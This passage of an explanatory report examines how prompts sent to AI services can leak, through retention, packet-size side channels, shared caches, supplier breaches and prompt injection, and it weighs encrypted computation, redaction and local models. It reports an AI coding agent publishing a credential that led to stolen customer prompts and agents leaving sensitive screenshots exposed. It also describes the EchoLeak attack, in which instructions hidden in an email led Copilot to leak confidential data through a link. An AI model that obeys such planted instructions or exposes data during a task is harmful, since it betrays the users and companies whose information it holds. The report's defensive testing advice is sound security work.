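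OpenRouter's customers can restrict their requests to endpoints labelled zero data retention (ZDR), or exclude providers that may store data. Opting out of training excludes only the providers that train on prompts, so a mathematician who changes only that setting may still send a draft to a company that keeps it. Sending a prompt directly to the company that runs the model leaves fewer places where the prompt can leak.

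### What encrypted traffic gives away

Chatbots usually send a response while they are still writing it, a few words at a time. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each packet or the time between packets. An encrypted packet is about as long as the text inside it plus a fixed amount, so longer words make larger packets. Anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or the operator of a hotel's Wi-Fi, can see a pattern of sizes and timings that depends on the response.

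*Whisper Leak*, published by Microsoft researchers in November 2025, showed that packet sizes and timing can reveal a conversation's topic. The researchers asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering in 100 different wordings, along with thousands of unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart using only packet sizes and timing. For many models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines how many of the money laundering conversations they found with how many of the conversations they flagged were actually about money laundering.

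A real eavesdropper would be looking for a rare topic in a lot of other traffic, so even at a low error rate, false alarms could outnumber correct matches. The researchers therefore estimated how well the classifier would work if only one conversation in 10,000 was on the topic. For many models, they could set it to find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. If 100 of a million conversations were about money laundering, the eavesdropper would find 5 to 20 of them and could be fairly sure about each.

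The attack doesn't recover any text, and the eavesdropper has to pick a topic and train a classifier for it in advance. It seriously endangers someone who asks about a banned subject in a country that monitors the internet, but a rival is much less likely to use it against a mathematician. ZDR and attestation don't protect against it, because a server that stores nothing can still send packets of the same sizes.

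OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random text of varying length to each piece of a response, so packet sizes no longer match the words. Mistral made a similar change. The researchers also tested sending several tokens together and inserting dummy packets. Each method made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. Developers can avoid most of the problem by asking for the whole response at once. A virtual private network (VPN) hides the pattern from anyone watching the hotel's Wi-Fi, but not from everyone further along the route.

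### What a shared cache gives away

If customers share a cache, an attacker can guess the beginning of another customer's prompt, send it and see whether the response comes unusually fast.

This works best when most of the prompt is predictable. Suppose a hospital's program always sends the same instructions, then one of 300 diagnoses, then one of 2,000 surnames. Guessing both together could take 600,000 attempts, but guessing the diagnosis first and then the surname would take at most 2,300. However, caches usually match text in blocks of many tokens, so the attacker can separate the guesses only if the blocks happen to end in the right places. The cache also stores each guess, which makes it hard to repeat a doubtful measurement.

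An unpublished proof is safe from this attack because nobody can guess a page of it. But someone who already has a document, such as a leaked memo, could use the attack to check whether anyone had recently pasted it into the service.

Gu and colleagues' cache test is a rare experiment by outsiders to check whether providers keep customers' data separate. They compared response times for strings that another account had already sent with those for new strings. If the accounts had separate caches, the two sets of times should have differed only by chance. At seven of the 17 providers the difference was larger than that, and the warnings that followed led at least five providers to make changes.

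### Breaches at suppliers

Some prompts leak because a supplier kept a copy for a reason it considered legitimate. Together AI, which hosts models, collected samples of customers' prompts in June and July 2026 for software testing. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's AI coding agents later published a credential for the private store holding the samples. An intruder used the credential to download them, including five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

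Users may never have heard of the company that loses their text. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, November 2026) reports that a security incident at Fireworks AI exposed conversations that people had typed into Notion, a note-taking service. Small developers can be careless too. AppleInsider's *Highly insecure AI apps in the App Store* describes a public list of 198 iPhone apps that exposed their users' data.

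Attested services also depend on third-party software. In November 2026, an intruder used a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running models, to break into a NEAR AI server. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in its confidential mode.

NEAR AI also found that the intruder had downloaded account details of about 100 users, including names and email addresses. ZDR doesn't cover this kind of data, because a provider has to keep names and billing details to run the business. It also doesn't cover anything a customer sends the provider other than through the model. If a mathematician emails the support team a failed prompt with the draft in it, the draft is in the company's mail system.

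### Assistants with access to mail and files

An assistant connected to someone's mail and files can leak them by following a stranger's instructions. A language model receives the user's request and the documents as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those someone else has hidden in a document. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

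In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security described such a flaw, which it named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's own mail and documents. The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email that contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal files, follow the instructions, and put confidential details into a web link. The employee's program opened the link automatically, so the employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

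This attack could have succeeded even if Microsoft had kept every promise about training, storage and staff access, and attestation had confirmed that the server was running the right software. The attack needs an assistant that can read confidential files, takes in text from strangers and can send data out, so removing any one of these abilities blocks it. For example, a hospital could let an assistant read patients' records but not open web links or send messages.

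Agents can also expose data without an attacker. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* that AI agents had left screenshots containing companies' sensitive data in the open.

### What a customer can test

Customers with some technical skill can test for several of these leaks without the provider's cooperation, but they can't check most promises about training or storage that way.

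| Leak | Test | What a clean result can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trackers on the page | Type an unusual phrase, switch between chats and search the browser's record of outgoing data for the phrase or the title | Data that the site encodes, or that the provider passes on from its own servers |
| Theft or logging along the route | Put a canary key in some prompts and watch for attempts to use it | Someone who reads the prompt but doesn't try the key |
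| Packet sizes | Record the connection and compare packet sizes with the length of the text | Patterns in the timing |
| Shared cache | Send a new random text from one account, repeat it from another and compare the speed with that of other new texts | Sharing that doesn't change the speed |
| Prompt injection | Connect the assistant to a test mailbox with fake data and send it harmless hidden instructions | Instructions that an attacker words differently |

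Testing for trackers may get harder. *Tracking Conversations* notes that ChatGPT's page sent some analytics data to chatgpt.com, the provider's own address. A user can see such data leave the browser but can't see whether the provider then forwards it to another company.

Canary keys are probably the most useful of these tests, because they work across a chain of companies. Moore recommends that developers plant them in their own prompts and treat any use of one as a security incident. An opened link is weaker evidence than a used key. Dragos saw large US providers open links after a request too, and security software may do this automatically, but such software has no good reason to log in to someone else's Amazon account.

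The Dragos thieves gave themselves away because they wanted credentials. A thief who wanted the mathematician's proof could copy the draft and ignore the key beside it without setting off the alarm.

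## Can a user get the benefit of AI without trusting the provider?

Contracts, audits and attestation all leave readable text on a machine that someone else controls. A user who won't accept that can send only the parts that aren't secret, run a model on hardware they control, or encrypt the text in a way that lets a server compute on it without decrypting it. Encrypted computation gives the strongest protection but is still thousands of times too slow for ordinary use. Leaving out the secret parts works well for a patient's name, but badly when the secret is the idea the user wants help with, as it might be for a mathematician. That user's realistic choice is usually between a weaker model on hardware they control and a stronger one in the cloud.

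### Adding numbers without seeing them

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result that only the user can read. A toy version shows how this is possible. The user picks a secret key, 1,009, and encrypts a small number by adding it to a random multiple of the key:

- 12 becomes 57 × 1,009 + 12 = 57,525.
- 30 becomes 83 × 1,009 + 30 = 83,777.

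The server adds the two encrypted numbers and returns 141,302. The user divides this by 1,009 and gets a remainder of 42, which is 12 + 30. If the server multiplies the encrypted numbers instead, the user gets a remainder of 360, which is 12 × 30.

This version isn't secure, because anyone who learned what two of the encrypted numbers stood for could work out the key from their common factor. Real schemes mix in small random errors to prevent that. They also allow only a limited number of multiplications in a row before the server has to refresh the encrypted numbers. This step, called bootstrapping, is much slower than the other operations, according to *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026).

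### Why language models are hard to run this way

A language model mostly multiplies and adds, which can be done on encrypted data. But it also needs exponentials, divisions and square roots. For example, a step called softmax uses exponentials and a division to decide how much weight each earlier token gets. CKKS, the encryption scheme that most of these systems use, can't compute these functions directly, so the server has to replace them with polynomials, which need only multiplication and addition (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*).

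A polynomial is a good substitute only over a limited range. For example, the exponential eˣ is roughly 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 when x is near zero. At x = 1 this gives 2.67, close to the true value of 2.72, but at x = −5 it gives −12.3, when the true value is 0.007. Covering a wider range takes a longer polynomial, which requires more multiplications and more bootstrapping. The problem is worse in language models because a few of their internal numbers are far larger than the rest, and the polynomial has to cover those too.

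Researchers have found ways to narrow the range. Fan and colleagues shrink the inputs to softmax before applying the polynomial, then undo the shrinking by repeatedly squaring and rescaling the results. Park and colleagues spread unusually large numbers across many positions. For some of the hardest steps, *ROSETTA* (2026) replaces polynomials with table lookups by switching to a second encryption scheme.

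The ordinary steps also take a lot of time and memory. In a typical layer of Fan and colleagues' system, multiplying by the model's weights took about half the time. *Cerium* (2025) reports that the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model took up 112 terabytes in the form that encrypted computation needs. The researchers compressed them to just under one terabyte. Processing a prompt of 128 tokens, or about 100 English words, still required 5,890 bootstrapping operations.

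### Splitting a secret between servers

Secure multiparty computation splits each number into shares and gives one share to each participant. Suppose everyone keeps only the last three digits of any result. To share the number 12, the user gives server A a random number, 817, and gives server B 195, because the two add up to 1,012. To share 30, the user sends 391 to A and 639 to B.

Server A adds its shares and keeps 208. Server B adds its own and keeps 834. The user adds these to get 1,042 and keeps the last three digits, 042. The answer is right, although each server received only numbers that looked random.

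The servers can add secret numbers without communicating, but they must exchange messages to multiply two of them, and softmax takes many rounds of messages. If one AI company ran both servers, it could add the shares and read the prompt, so independent organisations have to run them and must not pool their shares. The user's own device can instead be one of the two participants, which removes the risk of the two operators pooling shares but sends all the traffic over the user's internet connection.

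*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that use homomorphic encryption, multiparty computation or both. In 55 of them, the privacy guarantee holds only if the participants follow the agreed procedure. Even when they do, outsiders may be able to see how long the prompt is.

### How slow is it?

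The table lists some of the best recent results, along with PUMA, an older three-server system that still performs well. The PUMA and BumbleBee figures come from Das and colleagues' review. The times are not directly comparable because the hardware and tasks differ.

| System | Model size | Who computes | Time | Data exchanged during the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurboFHE (2026) | 8 billion parameters | One server with eight GPUs | 21.6 seconds to process a 128-token prompt | None |
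| Park and colleagues (2026) | 7 billion | One server with eight GPUs | 33 seconds per token of the response | Little |
| Cachemir (2026) | 8 billion | One server with one GPU | About 97 seconds per token | Little |
| FuseFSS (2026) | GPT-2, about 0.1 billion | Two independent servers | 1.1 seconds for one pass over 128 tokens | 0.78 GB, plus 12 GB of keys prepared in advance |
| PUMA (2023) | 7 billion | Three independent servers | 164 seconds per token | 2.1 GB per token |
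| BumbleBee (2025) | 7 billion | The user and the provider | 832 seconds per token | 5.6 GB per token |

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured only the time to process the prompt, before the model writes anything. Park and colleagues also measured the time to generate the response. At 33 seconds per token, a 300-token explanation for the patient would occupy eight GPUs for two and three-quarter hours. *Cachemir* (2026) needs only one GPU but takes about three times as long per token.

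In most of these designs, the user's device has to take part after every token. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) describes a system that also chooses the next token under encryption, so the user can send a prompt and disconnect. It took 544 seconds per token with the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

Without encryption, one GPU can process the 128-token prompt in about 0.02 seconds, according to *Cerium*. The encrypted version took 241 seconds on the same type of GPU, about 12,000 times as long. Das and colleagues put the usual slowdown at 1,000 to 100,000 times. They also found that the largest model anyone had run with full protection had 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024. Leading models have more than a trillion parameters.

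Multiparty computation can be faster, but it moves very large amounts of data. *FuseFSS* (2026) improves on SIGMA, an earlier system that holds the 13-billion-parameter record but needs hundreds of gigabytes of fresh keys for each query at that size. Das and colleagues estimate that a model with 70 billion parameters would need 1.4 terabytes. With BumbleBee, just moving the data for one token over a 100-megabit home connection would take more than seven minutes.

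Some work can tolerate such delays. *Cerium* suggests screening genetic data for disease risk, or helping a law firm find relevant client documents during legal discovery, which typically takes weeks. Park and colleagues reduce the computation needed by encrypting only the end of a prompt. In their test, the first 3,968 tokens were readable and the last 128 were encrypted. A hospital could leave its general instructions unencrypted and encrypt the part about the patient. This method suits the mathematician less well, because a readable list of background papers would reveal the topic.

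Users can't adopt either method by themselves. *From Models to Services* (2026) points out that the provider has to run the protocol, and no leading provider appears to offer a chatbot that works this way. Cost is probably the main reason, but *FuseFSS* also warns that hiding prompts from the provider makes misuse harder to monitor. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are a much faster alternative, but the user has to trust the hardware and whoever has physical access to it.

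### Removing what the model doesn't need

Redaction works with any provider because the user's own software does it before sending the text. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) describes the usual method. A program on the user's computer looks for names, addresses and other identifying details, and replaces each with a label such as "PERSON_1". The same name always gets the same label, so the model can still follow who did what. The program then restores the real names in the response. The list that matches labels to names stays on the user's computer.

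The protection depends on how reliably the program finds identifying details. If it catches 95% of them and a discharge letter contains 20, the chance that it catches all 20 is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. Nearly two-thirds of such letters would leak at least one detail, assuming the misses are independent. In practice, a program that misses an unusual surname once may miss it every time. The rest of the letter can also identify someone, for example by mentioning a rare disease and an unusual job.

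Besides swapping names, a small language model on the user's computer can rewrite the whole question to leave out private background and send that version to a large remote model. It can then use the remote model's answer to write a response to the original question. For example, a doctor who asks how to explain a patient's new heart medicine doesn't need to mention the patient's divorce, even if it is in the notes.

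PAPILLON, a system that Li Siyan and colleagues published in 2025, is a useful test of this approach because the researchers measured both privacy and response quality. They used real chatbot queries that contained personal information. Their best version kept response quality high for 85.5% of the queries while leaking 7.5% of the personal information.

The later *P2Skill* (2026) sent fewer identifying details than every other method in its comparison that sent text to the cloud, but answering entirely on the local model preserved quality more often. This suggests that people could answer many everyday private questions on their own computers, without a remote model. The result may not hold for difficult work, because the researchers hadn't picked queries that were too hard for a small model.

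The rewriting is also unreliable in ways a user may not notice. *PrivScope* (2026) found that the results of simply telling a local model to rewrite a request to protect privacy depended heavily on the model. The user should therefore read the new version before sending it.

### When the question is the secret

Redaction works for the discharge letter because the model can explain a heart condition without knowing who the patient is. It doesn't work for the mathematician, because the secret is the argument itself, and the model can't check the argument without seeing it.

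*Need to Know* (2026) measures privacy by counting a sensitive detail as leaked only if the remote model didn't need it for the task. That rule is sensible for medical notes, but under it a mathematician who sent an entire unpublished proof for checking would have leaked nothing, because the model needs every step.

Disguising some technical questions can help keep them private. *ReCast* (2026) describes a way to do this for numerical problems. The user's computer changes the topic and the numbers, asks the remote model for a program that solves the disguised problem, and runs that program locally on the real numbers. A company could turn a question about its unannounced merger into one about merging two farms. The disguise is enough here because the company only needs to hide the topic and the figures, not the method of calculation. It works less well for a new proof, where the secret is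 usually the method itself, which anyone who knows the field would recognize even with the variables renamed.

The mathematician can still send less by asking only the abstract question instead of sharing the whole draft, as Wu recommends. If the proof depends on a standard inequality, a question about that inequality reveals very little, since thousands of other people might ask it. But a question about an unusual inequality can give away the main idea by itself. Splitting the proof into 20 innocent-looking questions doesn't solve this if they all come from one account, because the provider could put them back together.

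### Running the model yourself

A user who downloads an open-weight model can give it the whole proof without sending anything to a provider. The main drawback is that open-weight models are less capable. As of December 2026, the best ones, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the best closed models. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the gap averaged about three months, and that models small enough for a single gaming GPU trailed the leaders by 6 to 12 months.

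Using a model a few months behind the best hardly matters for rewriting a discharge letter. It matters much more in mathematics, where models improved so quickly in 2026 that one could find a proof that a model a few months older could not. Paying for a cloud service doesn't close the gap completely, because OpenAI produced its disputed results with internal models that no outside mathematician could use.

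The hardware a user needs depends mostly on the model's size. Each parameter takes up half a byte of memory if the user compresses the weights to four bits, which usually makes the model slightly less accurate. Long conversations need extra memory. The prices below are rough 2025 figures for the GPUs alone.

| Model size | Memory for the weights | Suitable hardware | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
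| 8 billion parameters | 4 GB | A laptop with 16 GB of memory | Nothing extra |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | One workstation GPU with 96 GB | $8,500 |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | Eight of these GPUs in a server | $68,000 |

The best open-weight models tend to be near the bottom of the table, so a mathematician with only a laptop is much further behind than the headline gap suggests. A university department, however, could share one server among dozens of people.

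### Is a local model really private?

An assistant that runs its model locally may still send text to a web search or a remote tool. The simplest test is to disconnect the computer from the internet and see what stops working. For the most sensitive work, the user can leave it disconnected.

The downloaded files are another risk. Weights are only numbers, but some file formats can also contain code that runs when the user opens the file. The software that runs the model could also send data out, and Wu warns that an update can change the software's behaviour after the user has stopped paying attention. Users can reduce these risks by choosing a format that holds only numbers, downloading from the original developer, and blocking the software's access to the network.

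Text can also leak when nothing in the set-up is malicious. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examined consumer software for running models and found weaknesses in how it loads models, how long prompts stay in memory, what the chat apps save and how well it separates users. It also cites internet scans that found some people's local models open to anyone. These people may have installed the models for privacy and put them online by accident.

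Finally, few people guard a laptop as well as a large company guards a data centre. A thief could take the laptop, a colleague with administrator rights could read its files, or an automatic backup could copy the chat history to the cloud. Encrypting the disk and excluding the chats from backups help, but somebody has to remember to do both.

Wu considers an even stronger objection, that people often compare a carelessly used consumer chatbot account with a perfect offline computer, when a hospital's real choice is between a cloud service with a good contract and a local system that its own staff might misconfigure. Wu concedes that the cloud service is the better choice for most organisations most of the time, except when information is so valuable that even a small chance of exposure is unacceptable.

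### Renting a server

Someone who can't afford the hardware can rent it from a cloud company and install an open-weight model there. The text still goes to another company's computer, but the user chooses the software and decides whether it keeps any logs. No AI provider receives the prompts, scans them for misuse or selects them for training. The cloud company's staff could still access the machine, so the user is trusting that company instead of an AI developer. Some cloud companies also develop AI, so a user might prefer one that doesn't.

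Eight data-centre GPUs with 80 GB each are enough to run a trillion-parameter model. Renting them at $3 an hour each, a typical price in 2025, would cost $24 an hour. That comes to $960 a month for 40 hours of use, or about $17,000 if they are left on all month. The user has to delete the data before returning the machine. Renting a server with a TEE adds protection against the cloud company's staff but slightly slows the model.

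### The letter and the proof

Encrypted computation is too slow for the discharge letter, and a leading cloud model isn't necessary. A hospital with capable IT staff should probably run a model of around 70 billion parameters on its own server. The hospital would lose a little quality and have to secure and update the server itself. The doctor has to check the doses in the patient's version whichever model is used.

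A small clinic without IT staff is likely to make mistakes running its own server. It would do better to redact its letters and send them to a provider that has signed a business associate agreement and offers zero data retention. Redaction will miss some names, and the clinic can't verify that the provider deletes them. But the provider has a legal duty to protect them, and most of the letters it receives won't obviously identify anyone.

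For the proof, the answer depends on how much help the mathematician still needs. Suppose the mathematician is stuck, and a leading cloud model would raise the chance of finishing first from 50% with an open-weight model to 70%. Let q be the chance that sending the draft causes the mathematician to lose priority. The cloud model is the better choice if

0.7 × (1 − q) > 0.5

This is true for any q below about 29%, and few people would put the risk that high. If the proof is nearly finished and needs only checking and polishing, the chance of finishing first might be 97% with the open-weight model and 98% with the cloud one. The cloud model is then better only if q is below about 1%. These probabilities are made up, but a stronger model probably helps most when the mathematician is stuck, and much less once the main idea works.

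The mathematician could reasonably use a cloud model with zero data retention for the step holding up the work, and send it as little of the draft as possible. Once the main idea works, the mathematician can move everything to a rented or university server. If the proof is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, the final check can run on a laptop without any AI model.

Under this plan, the mathematician can't be certain that the early work stays confidential and has to finish with a somewhat less capable model. Moving to a private server also doesn't retrieve the idea already typed into the cloud service. Someone who can probably finish without the stronger model, or who would rather finish late than risk losing the idea, should use a private model from the first draft.
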